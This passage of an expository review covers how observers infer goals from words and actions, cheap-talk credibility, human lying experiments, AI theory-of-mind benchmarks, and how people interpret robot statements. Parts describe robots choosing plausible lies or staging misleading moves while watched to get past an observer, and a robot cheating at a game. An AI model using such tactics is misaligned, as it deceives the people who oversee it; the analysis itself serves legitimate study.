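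However, when the demonstrations were noisier than the model assumed, the joint method kept only 38 to 50 per cent, even though the data contained just one demonstration alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. Having several sources helps only if the model doesn't give too much weight to the faulty one. Baur and colleagues tested only wrong noise levels and wrong thresholds, which are much milder errors than failing to account for a speaker who says "toast" for her friends' benefit.

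Some conflicts disappear once the observer interprets the person's words and actions together. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a person tells a robot to "stay away" without saying from what, and a demonstration that avoids a laptop shows that the person meant the laptop. The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier language-based methods. It addresses vague instructions, though, and Alice's request for the shortest flight was clear.

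### Asking the speaker

A person's actions can also fail to show what they care about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee, whose demonstrations pass a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it. In their model, the probability of a demonstration depends on the product of how much a feature matters to the person and how much attention they paid to it. The product is zero if either is zero, so the robot can't distinguish indifference from inattention, however many similar demonstrations it sees.

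Their robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them, filters out those that a language model classifies as irrelevant, and names the rest. For example, it might say that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and ask for another demonstration. Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The learned reward improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the robot named the feature. It got slightly worse when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, or showed what it had learned before asking. The gain is small, but the participants already knew that the laptop mattered, so the robot helped only by reminding them.

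*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), by the same researchers, combines questions with a wider posterior. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person taught well and flattens its beliefs only about the neglected ones. It then shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better. This is much more selective than MIRD, which cannot detect where either source is reliable. In simulation, the learned reward after five questions was 13 per cent better than with a standard method that started from the uncorrected beliefs. But the robot loses good information if it wrongly classes a well-taught feature as neglected.

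Telling people which feature to think about also helped the 12 participants in that study. In simulations with only one neglected feature, however, performance rose over the first few questions and then fell, because answers about the laptop alone could not show how much the laptop mattered compared with everything else. One participant said they weren't sure how much to prioritise the feature over the others.

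Alice's assistant should therefore ask her to choose between the $2, 5-hour flight and the $6, 2-hour one, rather than ask whether she cares about time. Her choice shows whether saving an hour is worth more than $1.33 to her. With one more question of this kind, the assistant can identify the best of the four flights.

Concrete choices also help because people are not very good at describing what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74 per cent of people's later choices from their earlier ones and 71 per cent from their written instructions. Two observed choices were enough to match the accuracy it reached with the instructions. Results varied widely between people, and about a quarter got better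 results from their instructions. When participants had to pick a method, they picked the one that worked better for them about as often as they would have by guessing.

Ellis and Huang also found that when the two sources implied different choices, Claude was more likely than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to follow the written instructions.

Asking about the toast is harder. If Alice said "toast" to impress her friends, she will probably say it again if the assistant asks in front of them. The assistant could ask her in private, or have her order tomorrow's lunch today. If she still orders toast and then swaps it for cake when the trolley comes round, weakness of will is the better explanation. Both tests work only if Alice has no reason to mislead the assistant itself.

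## Speakers with reasons to mislead

So far the observer has used a fixed utterance model, in which, for example, a robot bound for the storeroom has a 5 per cent chance of saying "dock". But a robot that knows how the observer interprets its words can choose them to produce the conclusion it wants. How often it says something false then depends on what the observer does after hearing it.

Suppose a storekeeper locks the storeroom whenever she thinks a robot is probably heading there. She uses the figures for careless robots, so "I am going to the dock" favours the dock by 19 to 1, and she leaves the door open. A robot that wants the storeroom and knows this will always say "dock". A robot that wants the dock says it too, so the sentence now has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the storekeeper finds out and stops listening, robots no longer gain anything by lying. Some may then go back to telling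 the truth, which would make their statements informative again.

A robot's record of honesty may not help an observer much. Even if the robot has named its destination correctly a thousand times when nobody would have stopped it, that is little evidence of what it will say when an honest answer could keep a door locked.

### What makes a message credible

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and does not bind the speaker. In 1996 Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin proposed two conditions under which cheap talk about the speaker's own plans should be credible. *Words, Deeds, and Lies* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2006) restates the conditions and applies them to three games.

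A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it and chose the response that was best for the listener. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants that response when the message is true but not when it is false.

A robot and a porter might need to lift a crate together in the storeroom. The robot says, "I am going to the storeroom." This message is self-committing, because a porter who believes it does best to go there, and the robot then does best to go as well. It is also self-signalling, because a robot that planned to go to the dock instead would gain nothing from having the porter wait by the crate.

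Suppose two robots need the dock's only charger. Each would like to use it immediately, but if both go, they block each other. The message "I am going to the charger" is self-committing, because if the other robot believes it, that robot will hold back and the speaker can then charge. But the message is not self-signalling, because even a robot that secretly plans to hold back would like the other one to hold back too, so that the charger is free for later.

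Finally, suppose that two robots are each supposed to sweep half of a shared corridor. Each would rather save its battery whatever the other does, although both prefer a clean corridor to one that neither has swept. The message "I will sweep my half" fails both conditions. A listener that believes the message still does best by not sweeping, but an honest speaker wants the listener to sweep. The speaker also does best by not sweeping, even when the listener believes the message.

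The storekeeper's difficulty is that the message "dock" is not self-signalling, because the robots with the strongest reason to make her believe it are the ones that want the storeroom.

### Words against past deeds

The crate, the charger and the sweeping correspond to the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, three standard games. In each game a player can cooperate (go to the crate, leave the charger, sweep) or defect. Duffy and Feltovich had 240 people, mostly students, play ten rounds of each game for money, with a new partner every round. From the second round on, one player in each pair sent a message saying which action they intended to take. The receiver also saw what the sender had done in the previous round. In half of the sessions, receivers also saw the sender's previous message, so they could tell whether the sender had kept their word.

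In the sessions where past messages stayed hidden, 56 per cent of messages in the Prisoner's Dilemma matched what the sender then did, compared with 73 per cent in Chicken and 89 per cent in the Stag Hunt. The two conditions predict this order, although senders in the Prisoner's Dilemma were more honest than the theory predicts. Senders' past actions matched their next ones 73 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 68 per cent in Chicken and 89 per cent in the Stag Hunt. When receivers could check for past lies, the share of truthful messages rose to 64 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 81 per cent in Chicken.

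These averages combine promises to cooperate with announcements of defection, which differ greatly as evidence. Senders in the Prisoner's Dilemma announced cooperation 392 times and cooperated in only 176 of those rounds. They announced defection 148 times and defected in 128. The table converts the counts from the same sessions into likelihood ratios, each in favour of the action the signal indicates.

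| Signal | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says they will cooperate | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Cooperated last time | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Says they will defect | 3.6 | 12.9 | 2.8 |
| Defected last time | 2.1 | 9.7 | 2.4 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, past cooperation was better evidence than a promise to cooperate, but an announcement of defection was better evidence than past defection. People seldom have a reason to falsely announce that they will defect. In Chicken, announcements were slightly better evidence than past behavior for both cooperation and defection.

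Seeing both a message and a past action helped only when the two agreed. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, players with no signals cooperated 22 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 61 per cent in the Stag Hunt. With messages alone, the figures were 40 and 84 per cent. When a message and a past action conflicted, outcomes in these two games were about the same as with no signals. In Chicken, such conflict made no clear difference to cooperation or to the players' combined winnings.

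Duffy and Feltovich also tested whether a sender's message or earlier action better predicted the sender's play when the two conflicted. Their statistical model allowed for some people being more cooperative than others. In all three games, senders who promised to cooperate after defecting were more likely to cooperate than senders who announced defection after cooperating. By this measure, messages predicted play better than earlier actions did, but receivers gave messages more weight only in the Stag Hunt.

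The result is weaker than it sounds, because the statistical model separates a sender's general willingness to cooperate from the signals, and a receiver who meets a sender once cannot do that. In the raw counts from the sessions with visible past messages, past actions predicted behavior better than messages did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, senders who had defected and now promised to cooperate did so in 21 of 146 cases, while senders who had cooperated and now announced defection still cooperated in 8 of 26. Past actions were also slightly better predictors in the other two games. A receiver who ignored promises in the Prisoner's Dilemma was therefore behaving sensibly.

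The saying that actions speak louder than words is a fairly good guide to promises when the speaker would gain by breaking them, but a bad guide to warnings and admissions.

A past lie also helped predict whether a sender would keep a new promise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, senders who had promised to cooperate, defected, and then promised again to a new partner kept the new promise 7 times out of 93. Senders who had openly announced their defection before promising to cooperate kept the promise 14 times out of 53. Receivers' choices did not clearly show that they used this information, but senders may still have worried that receivers would use it. Among senders who had just kept a promise to cooperate and were making another, cooperation fell from 85 per cent to 70 per cent in the last round, when no later partner could learn whether they had kept their word.

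### Promises that listeners discount

Players in these games could say only one of two things. When speakers can choose how much to promise, they can exaggerate, and listeners can allow for the exaggeration. Casella, Kartik and colleagues studied this in *Communication in context*, using a game in which a sender makes a non-binding promise of how much money to share with a receiver, who then decides whether to play. If the receiver declines, each gets $2. If the receiver accepts, the sender gets $10 and decides how to split it. In a second version, two senders make promises and the receiver can choose between them.

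Competition between senders raised the average promise in the laboratory from $4.90 to $5.90, but barely changed the amounts that senders gave or that receivers expected. With one sender, promises of $6 were rare, and more than half of the people who made them gave nothing. With two senders, fewer than a fifth of those who promised $6 gave nothing. Receivers in the laboratory who heard a competing sender promise $6 most often expected $5. Online participants took promises more literally, and 44 per cent of them expected the full $6.

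Casella and colleagues explain this by assuming two kinds of sender, those who always pay what they promised and those who always keep the money. If the two kinds are equally common, a promise of $5 is worth $2.50 on average, which is better than the $2 for declining. An honest sender with no rival has no reason to promise more than it takes to be accepted. With a rival, an honest sender may promise more to win, but a high promise also attracts every sender who intends to pay nothing. A receiver can then be indifferent between a modest promise that is probably honest and a generous one that may not be, so both kinds of promise persist. Payments in the experiment varied more than this explanation predicts.

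Suppose several robots compete for a porter's time, and each says it will reach the storeroom in five minutes when it means six. A porter who knows this custom expects six minutes, so the robots mislead nobody, even though each statement is literally false. An utterance model fitted to speakers without rivals would misread these promises.

### Lies designed for a listener

A listener cannot correct for lies by subtracting a fixed amount from each report if the speaker adjusts each lie to what the listener will believe. In *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022), a sender draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and tells a receiver how many are red. The receiver can see the mix of colours in the box but not the draw, and either accepts the report or rejects it as a lie.

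If the receiver accepts, the sender scores a point for each red marble reported and the receiver scores a point for each blue one. If the receiver rejects a lie, the sender loses five points and the receiver gains five. If the receiver rejects a true report, both players score as if it had been accepted, but the receiver also loses five points. Each player tries to finish as far ahead of the other as possible.

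A sender has to balance gain against plausibility. Suppose she draws four red marbles. If she reports four and the receiver accepts it, she ends the round two points behind. Reporting seven puts her four points ahead if the receiver accepts it, and reporting nine puts her eight ahead, but either leaves her ten behind if the receiver rejects it. If the receiver rejects sevens 20 per cent of the time and nines 70 per cent, she ends up on average 1.2 points ahead by reporting seven and 4.6 behind by reporting nine, so she should report seven.

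In general, the value of reporting *r* when the true number is *k* is

value of reporting r = sum over responses of P(response | r) × sender's payoff

where the response is to accept or reject. The receiver's calculation runs in the opposite direction:

value of rejecting r ∝ sum over k of P(k) × P(sender reports r | k) × receiver's payoff

Here P(*k*) is how often a draw contains *k* red marbles. If 80 per cent of the marbles are red, a draw contains exactly seven about one time in five. If 20 per cent are red, this happens about once in 1,270 draws, so a report of seven is almost certainly a lie. The receiver's decision also depends on the payoffs. Rejecting a report of seven gains the receiver 14 points relative to the sender if it is a lie and loses 5 if it is true, so the receiver should reject it whenever the chance of a lie is above 26 per cent. For a report of two, the gain is only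 4 points, so the threshold is 56 per cent.

The sender's choice depends on what the receiver will reject, and the receiver's choice depends on what the sender will report. When the two are competing, this reasoning can cycle without settling. If receivers reject reports of seven, senders switch to six, receivers grow suspicious of six, and seven becomes believable again. Oey and colleagues avoid this by assuming that people reason to different depths. Some receivers reject at random, others assume that the sender thinks they reject at random, and others reason through more steps. The sender responds to a weighted mixture of these receivers, and both players choose much as a Boltzmann-rational agent does.

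A simpler account of lying is that people dislike big lies and just add a little to the truth. Another is that they assume nobody can spot a lie, in which case they should always tell the biggest one. In both accounts, the mix of marbles in the box doesn't affect the lie.

In the first experiment, 212 students played 100 rounds, alternating between sender and receiver, against a computer that they believed was a person. Senders lied more often when the truth was less profitable, and the mix of marbles in the box affected their lies. When red marbles earned them points and they had drawn five, their false reports averaged 4.8 if the box was 20 per cent red, 5.5 if it was 50 per cent and 6.3 if it was 80 per cent. The 4.8 is odd because it is below the true number, although the game rewarded overstatement. Oey and colleagues counted every false report as a lie, including slips. Draws of five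 red marbles were also rare in the 20 per cent box, so the estimate relies on a line fitted through other draws.

Receivers considered both how plausible a report was and what the sender stood to gain. When the sender earned points for red marbles, receivers most readily accepted a report of 2.5 red marbles if the box was 20 per cent red, 3.6 if it was evenly mixed and 4.6 if it was 80 per cent red. When the sender earned points for blue marbles, and so had a reason to understate the red ones, the figures were 5.4, 6.6 and about 7.

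These results do not show whether senders thought about the receiver's beliefs or just used their own sense of what was plausible. The second experiment, with 258 students, separated these explanations by letting the receiver see only part of the box through a window. The sender could see both the whole box and the part in the window, so a sender might know that only 20 per cent of the marbles were red while the receiver saw a sample that was 80 per cent red. Senders lied more often when the receiver's window showed more red. The receiver's view explained about 12 per cent of the variation in senders' false reports, and the true mix explained 0.3 per cent. However, senders' estimates of what the receiver believed were skewed towards what they themselves knew.

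Switching roles every round probably reminded players to think about the other side, and little was at stake. People can also be sensitive to plausibility without being good at catching liars. In earlier research, which mostly asked participants to judge speakers by their manner, they distinguished lies from truths only 54 per cent of the time.

The experiments complicate the earlier rule that a plausible statement should raise the observer's trust. That rule works for a careless robot, but a robot that plans its lies will look for plausible ones. If the storekeeper can see that the robot's battery is low, a robot trying to reach the storeroom should say, "I am going to the dock."

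### Staged actions

Actions can mislead in the same way. If the robot wants to reach the dock and knows that the observer can see only its first three steps, it can walk three squares right, wait until the observer has gone, and turn round. An observer who ignores this possibility puts the odds at 64 to 1 in favour of the storeroom. If one in ten robots bound for the dock does this, a robot bound for the dock has a probability of about 0.107 of taking three steps right, and the odds in favour of the storeroom fall below 5 to 1.

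Staging an action usually takes more effort than lying. The detour adds six moves to the robot's trip, while a false sentence adds none, so the robot will take the detour only if misleading the observer is worth more than six moves. This extra effort is a better reason to trust actions than the idea that they are inherently reliable. The actions that deserve the most trust are therefore the ones that would take the most effort to stage. For example, few robots would spend an hour charging at the dock just to hide their interest in the storeroom.

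Teo, Wu and colleagues, in *Leave a trace*, tested how people plan misleading actions and how others interpret them. In their scenes, two people share an apartment and one of them takes a snack from the fridge, dropping crumbs somewhere on the way back. A detective who assumes that people take the shortest route can use the crumbs to infer who did it, by ordinary inverse planning. A thief can exploit this by choosing a path with a low total cost:

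cost of a path = w × length + (1 − w) × chance that the detective accuses the thief

The weight *w* sets how much the thief cares about a short walk. Some researchers call this inverse inverse planning, because the thief plans around the detective's inferences about the thief's plans. A more sophisticated detective expects this and has to reverse the calculation once more.

One hundred people drew routes through nine apartment layouts, half as someone fetching a snack and half as someone stealing one and trying to avoid suspicion. The two groups took similar routes to the fridge. On the way back, the thieves' routes were about two tiles longer on average, and they often wandered around the kitchen so that the crumbs they dropped would not lead to their room. The model predicted the same pattern but with a larger detour of 4.5 tiles.

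Another hundred people played the detective, judging from the position of the crumbs which of the two had taken the snack. Those who knew that the culprit was trying to avoid suspicion gave less certain answers. That is reasonable when evidence may have been planted, but it does not show that they worked out where a deceptive thief would leave crumbs. Teo and colleagues found that the full model correlated with these detectives' judgements at 0.93, no better than a simple formula using only each suspect's distance from the fridge and from the crumbs (0.95) or a model in which suspects wander at random (0.94). Planning a deceptive action may be easier than seeing through one, since the detective has to reason one step further than the thief.

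### Helping, hindering and honest mistakes

Kevin is looking for a magazine, and Jessica tells him it is in the bedroom cabinet. He looks there and finds nothing. Jessica may have wanted to hinder him, or she may have wanted to help and been wrong about where it was.

*Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that one sentence can be two kinds of evidence. Kevin hears Jessica's sentence as a report about the magazine, while an onlooker can also treat it as an action that may reveal what she wants, but only when considered together with what she believed.

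Suppose the magazine could be in only two places, and Jessica is wrong about which one 10 per cent of the time. An onlooker thinks she is a helper with probability 0.8 and a hinderer with probability 0.2. A helper sends Kevin to the wrong place only if she is mistaken, which has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. A hinderer sends him there only if she is right about where the magazine is, which has probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If Jessica sends Kevin to the wrong place, the probability that she meant to hinder him is therefore 0.18 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.69. If she were wrong 30 per cent of the time, it would be 0.37. A helper with a false belief and a hinderer with a true one say the same thing, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed agents behave the same way. The onlooker therefore cannot be sure which she is from her words alone, but it would help to know whether she had opened the cabinet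 that morning.

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on cases like this, using 900 multiple-choice questions about 225 interactions in a simulated household. Each interaction is shown partly in video and partly in text. The questions are about what a character believes, whether the character wants to help or hinder the other person, and what the character thinks that person wants. Several combinations of these could explain the same behaviour, so each question includes some of them as given, such as that Jessica knew what was in the cabinet.

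The researchers' own method, LIMP, short for Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning, compares hypotheses about a character. Each hypothesis, H, combines a belief about the world, a social goal and a belief about the other person's goal:

P(H | words and actions) ∝ P(H) × product of P(action | H, events so far) × product of P(utterance | H, events so far)

This resembles the joint rule, but a speaker may now want to mislead someone, and earlier words can affect the probability of later actions. A vision model lists the actions in the video, and a language model combines them with the text, fills in gaps, writes out the hypotheses and estimates their probabilities. In one scene, a character puts a potato in the fridge and later tells the other person that it is there. The character also walks towards the table, which is quite likely for someone trying to hinder the other person.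 But a hinderer would be unlikely to tell the truth about the potato, so the utterance is evidence against hindering.

Shi and colleagues report that LIMP answered 76.6 per cent of the questions correctly, while GPT-4o, the language model it uses, scored 50.6 per cent when answering directly. They attribute this to language models being better at producing a lie for a character who wants to hinder another than at recognising that a character is lying; LIMP uses the model for the easier task. Without the inverse planning step, LIMP's score fell to 55.3 per cent. It still makes mistakes when the vision model's output includes something that did not happen, such as a person taking an item from a fridge that they only opened and closed.

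LIMP always uses the same three mental variables. *AutoToM* has a language model choose the variables for each question, starting with as few as possible. It adds a variable, or looks further back in time, when the gain in certainty justifies the extra computation. It answered 81.4 per cent of the questions correctly, close to the 84.0 per cent it reached when people specified the variables. The stopping rule rewards confidence, which is a weakness because an observer with a badly misspecified model can be very confident.

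Two methods from 2026 do better, largely by tracking events carefully. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents PDDL-Mind, in which a language model translates the scene into a formal planning language. An ordinary program then records where everything is and what each character has seen and heard, and the language model answers from that record. PIP-ToM, by Liao and colleagues, keeps a separate record for each character, including how the character learned each fact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. All the automatic methods in it use GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

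| Method | All questions | Helping or hindering |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.5 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4o answering directly | 50.6 | 39.6 |
| LIMP | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| AutoToM | 81.4 | – |
| PDDL-Mind | 88.8 | 92.0 |
| PIP-ToM | 92.6 | 84.3 |

The best overall score is now within a point of people's, but the human figure comes from just 18 participants, who answered a sample of 90 questions. GPT-4o's direct score varies from 42 to 64 per cent between papers, depending on how the researchers presented the scenes.

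Yi and colleagues argue that benchmarks like this one mainly test whether a system can read a scene correctly and remember what has happened. Giving GPT-4o the program's verified record raised its score from 79.6 to 88.8 per cent, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.6 per cent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 88.6 per cent with the full method. But when they examined 40 of the remaining errors on this benchmark and a similar one, they found that 27 were mistakes in reasoning from a correct record.

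The questions also make deception easier to recognise than in real life. *UserHarness* (2026) describes a simple check for them, in which a message that leads the listener to the right place suggests helping and one that leads the listener away from it suggests hindering. This works because the speaker's knowledge is given in the question. None of the questions is about how suspicious the speaker expects the listener to be, which the players in the marble game had to judge before every lie.

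## How people read a robot's words and actions

A person's words and actions come from the same mind, so an observer can usually expect the person's goal to influence what they say. This may not be true of a robot, because engineers can give it a voice that isn't connected to the software that plans its route. Someone who hears the robot speak may not know whether the two are connected.

### Where a robot's sentences come from

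Suppose the corridor robot's planner stores its current goal in memory, and a speech program looks up the goal and says "I am going to the storeroom" or "I am going to the dock". If the program names the wrong place one time in a hundred, its sentence favours the place it names by 99 to 1. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) studies a robot that describes its plan to an operator who meets it in a warehouse corridor. In the simulated version, the robot must collect two objects from the rooms at the ends of the corridor and leave by one of three doors. In half of the 12 scenarios, it must also recharge. Participants know where everything is at the start but not the robot's goal, and they use its sentences to predict its behaviour.

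Suppose the speech program has no access to the planner and picks one of its two sentences at random. The robot will name the right place half the time, but its words provide no evidence about its goal, because it is equally likely to say either sentence whatever the goal is.

A speech program can also be accurate without any connection to the planner. Suppose it reads out the day's schedule, which names the dock and the storeroom equally often. The planner follows the schedule on 80 per cent of trips. On the rest, a sensor warning makes it ignore the schedule and choose either destination with equal probability. The robot then names the right place on 90 per cent of trips, so the place it names is nine times as likely as the other to be its destination. But if a light on the robot shows that the planner has overridden the schedule, the two places are equally likely, and the announcement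 doesn't help predict where the robot will go.

Trips with the light off cannot show whether the speech program reads the planner or the schedule. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely could hear the robot make a true statement on each of a hundred such trips and still think so. The next time the light came on, the robot's statement would be only 3-to-1 evidence for the place it named. Trips with the light on are much more informative. If the robot named its destination correctly on five of them, its statement on the sixth would be about 65-to-1 evidence. An engineer could find out faster by giving the planner a new goal, leaving the schedule alone, and listening for a change in what the robot says.

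In these designs, the planner stores a goal. A robot trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, may not store one. Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer*, contrast such robots with Sonja, an earlier program that could respond to remarks such as "No, the other one." If Sonja was moving towards an amulet when it received this message, it dropped that target and looked for another amulet. It could do this because it had an explicit target to replace. A learned policy turns observations into actions, and nothing in it has to correspond to a target, so the robot cannot look up its own intention any more than an observer can.

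Fukuchi and colleagues propose that a robot should infer how its movements look to an observer. Their simulated agent moves around a field with two apples and two pears, while an observer sees only the middle of the field. The agent applies inverse planning to its own movements, using only what the observer could also have seen. In one episode, an agent trained to fetch pears began by moving towards the apples. The method estimated that an observer would think the agent wanted apples until it turned away from them. In scenes where people could see some intention in the agent's movements, the method correctly inferred which one.

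A robot could infer its goal from its own movements and announce it, but this would tell an observer who had seen the same movements nothing new. The robot could say something more useful if it first ran its policy many times in a simulated corridor and reported where it usually ended up. Because the same policy will control its wheels, the report would give observers evidence, even before the robot moved, of where it will go.

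### Whether people see goals in a robot's movements

People seem to explain a robot's behaviour in much the same way as a person's. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) gave 90 university students pictures and written descriptions of eight behaviours. For 47 students the agent was a person, and for the other 43 it was a humanoid robot. The students rated how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was, and judged seven kinds of explanation, including the agent's goals, its lasting dispositions and events outside its control.

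Students rated the person and the robot largely alike, and they agreed with one another about the robot almost as much as about the person. The systematic differences were in how plausible they found goals and dispositions as explanations, which matters for inverse planning because it explains all behavior by goals. The written descriptions also told the students what the agent was doing, so they did not have to infer it from movements.

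People can explain an agent's behaviour by its goals without believing that it really has any. Thellman and colleagues give the example of a cartoon where Donald Duck chases two chipmunks that are trying to steal his pancakes. Viewers follow the plot without thinking that Donald Duck exists or loves pancakes.

A stricter test is whether people rely on a robot's goal when they predict what it will do next. In *Conceptual Change in Beliefs About Agency*, Levin, Steger and colleagues asked 37 students to imagine an agent that reaches for a toy duck that is near a toy truck. The duck and the truck then swap places. Someone who thinks the agent wanted the duck should expect it to reach for the duck in its new place, while someone who thinks it was only repeating a movement should expect it to reach for the old place, where the truck now is. Three other scenarios tested similar predictions. Students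 made the goal-directed prediction 90 per cent of the time for a human, 44 per cent for a robot and 34 per cent for a computer.

Before making their predictions, the students watched a video about a robot. For about half of them, the narrator called the robot OSCAR and spoke of its curiosity and its own goals. The others heard about V5, a machine that processed data from its cameras. The description made little difference. After the first video, 47 per cent of predictions for the robot were goal-directed, compared with 40 per cent after the second, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. In earlier work by the same researchers, people made more goal-directed predictions for robots after repeatedly seeing them look at some objects rather than others.

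The two studies are compatible if people naturally describe a robot's behaviour in terms of goals but do not fully trust those goals to predict what it will do in new situations. Suppose the robot in the corridor has gone right to the storeroom every morning, and then the storeroom and the dock change places. An observer who uses inverse planning would expect the robot to go left, but many of Levin and colleagues' students would probably have expected it to go right again. Their expectation would have been reasonable, because many machines repeat fixed movements. An observer of an unfamiliar robot should therefore consider that it may be following a fixed routine, and cannot tell a routine from a goal until something in the corridor changes.

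### Learning a robot's objective by watching it

Most robots also have to balance several aims, such as speed and safety. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) studied whether people could learn this balance from examples of how a simulated self-driving car drove. The car's objective was a weighted sum of five quantities, including its closeness to another car, how much it turned and how far it was from its goal. On an empty road, almost any weights lead to the same driving. But if the self-driving car has to change lanes and another car is in the way, its choice between speeding up to cut in front and slowing down to merge behind shows how much weight it gives to safety.

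The researchers had the car choose its own examples. It used a model of how viewers would infer its objective to pick the situations in which its behaviour would most raise the probability of the true weights. An ideal viewer who knew the optimal path for every set of weights would need only one example, since it would rule out all the other weights. Huang and colleagues doubted that people could do this, so they also tried models of less exact viewers. In one, a viewer rules out a set of weights only if the path it would produce looks clearly different from the path the car took.

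After watching the examples, participants saw six new traffic situations. For each, they chose which of four paths matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence. The analysis of the main experiment included 161 people. People scored better with examples chosen for viewers who compare how paths look than with the single example chosen for the ideal observer. However, examples chosen using most of the other models of inexact viewers led to scores little better than the ideal observer's example did, and even the best model's examples were not clearly better than eight examples from random situations. The number of examples was unrelated to people's scores.

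Seeing both manoeuvres the car might make in a given kind of situation mattered more. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it always merged in front. When tested on a case where it merged behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. After the researchers made sure the examples covered both manoeuvres in each kind of situation, the car's chosen examples did work better than the random ones, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

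An observer who inferred the car's weights would not make this mistake, because the same weights can favour cutting in when the gap is large and waiting when it is small. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may partly learn what the car does in each kind of situation, without working out why. This resembles the expectation that a robot will reach for the same place after the duck has moved. Inverse planning may therefore describe people's judgements about a robot less well in new situations than it did in the simple mazes.

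### Stating the objective instead

A designer who knows a robot's objective could tell people what it is. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many ways to explain a robot's reward function. Stating the reward directly was effective whether the function had few features or many. But people had more trouble understanding functions with more features, and a full or nearly full description increased their mental workload. Summaries that grouped or simplified the features were the next most effective. For complicated functions, people also found these summaries less demanding and liked them better.

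The car shows why a complete description can be hard to use. Huang and colleagues gave it weights of −64, −0.1, −1, −0.1 and −0.5. Together with definitions of the five quantities, these numbers determine everything the car will do, but few passengers could use them to predict whether it was about to brake. A passenger would probably find it more useful to hear that the car is not especially cautious about keeping its distance from other cars, although that leaves out most of the detail.

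Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, found that agreement between a person and a machine about rewards has two separate parts: whether they give similar weights to similar features, and whether they would act in similar ways given the same reward function. Someone can therefore know what a robot values and still predict its actions badly. In experiments that also varied how many tasks people did at once and how many robots were in the team, Sanneman found the same trade-off between giving people complete information and keeping their workload low.

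On this evidence, a direct statement is the best single way to teach people what a robot's objective is. It is less clearly the best way to help them predict what the robot will do, because understanding a reward and anticipating behaviour are different skills. In their robot-arm experiment, Merker and colleagues also found that telling people worked better than showing them, but they measured how well participants taught the robot and did not ask them to predict its behaviour.

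These descriptions were also accurate, because the researchers knew the reward. People may not assume that a robot's explanation of itself is accurate. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot that could either tell a human teammate what to do or explain its own actions. Commands communicated objectives most effectively, and people continued to trust the robot. When the robot explained its actions, many participants questioned whether the explanations were true.

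### Robots that cheat

Suppose a robot plays rock-paper-scissors, loses, and announces that it has won. It may be trying to cheat, or its camera may have misread the other player's hand. If it instead changes its own hand from paper to rock after losing, a misreading is a much less convincing explanation.

*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2010 experiment by Elaine Short and colleagues in which participants played a game against a robot that either was fair, falsely announced that it had won, or changed its gesture to win. Judging by how much participants talked to the robot, they treated it more like an agent when it cheated in either way than when it was fair. The effect was larger when the robot changed its gesture than when it only made a false claim. Short and colleagues concluded that cheating suggested a desire to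 win.

Inverse planning gives the same pattern if faults produce false sentences more often than they produce winning moves. Suppose one robot in twenty is a cheat. After losing, a cheat makes a false claim half the time, and a fair robot does so by mistake 5 per cent of the time. The false claim is 10 times as likely from a cheat, so it raises the probability that the robot is a cheat from 0.05 to 0.34. If a cheat instead changes its gesture half the time, and a fault in a fair robot's hand produces the winning gesture once in 200 losses, the changed gesture is 100 times as likely from a cheat and raises the probability to 0.84. These numbers are invented, but it is hard to make the false claim the stronger evidence without assuming that robots' hands are less reliable than their speech.

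A later experiment by Litoiu and colleagues, which Yasuda and colleagues also describe, supports this explanation. The robot sometimes changed its gesture to win, lose or tie. People were more likely to see it as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other case, so an unexpected hand movement was not enough by itself. Turning a loss into a win makes sense if the robot's goal is to win, whereas turning a win into a loss looks more like a malfunction. Litoiu and colleagues preferred a different explanation, that people have an evolved ability to detect cheats who exploit them. The results fit both explanations, because the robot's cheating served its apparent goal only when it also harmed the other player.

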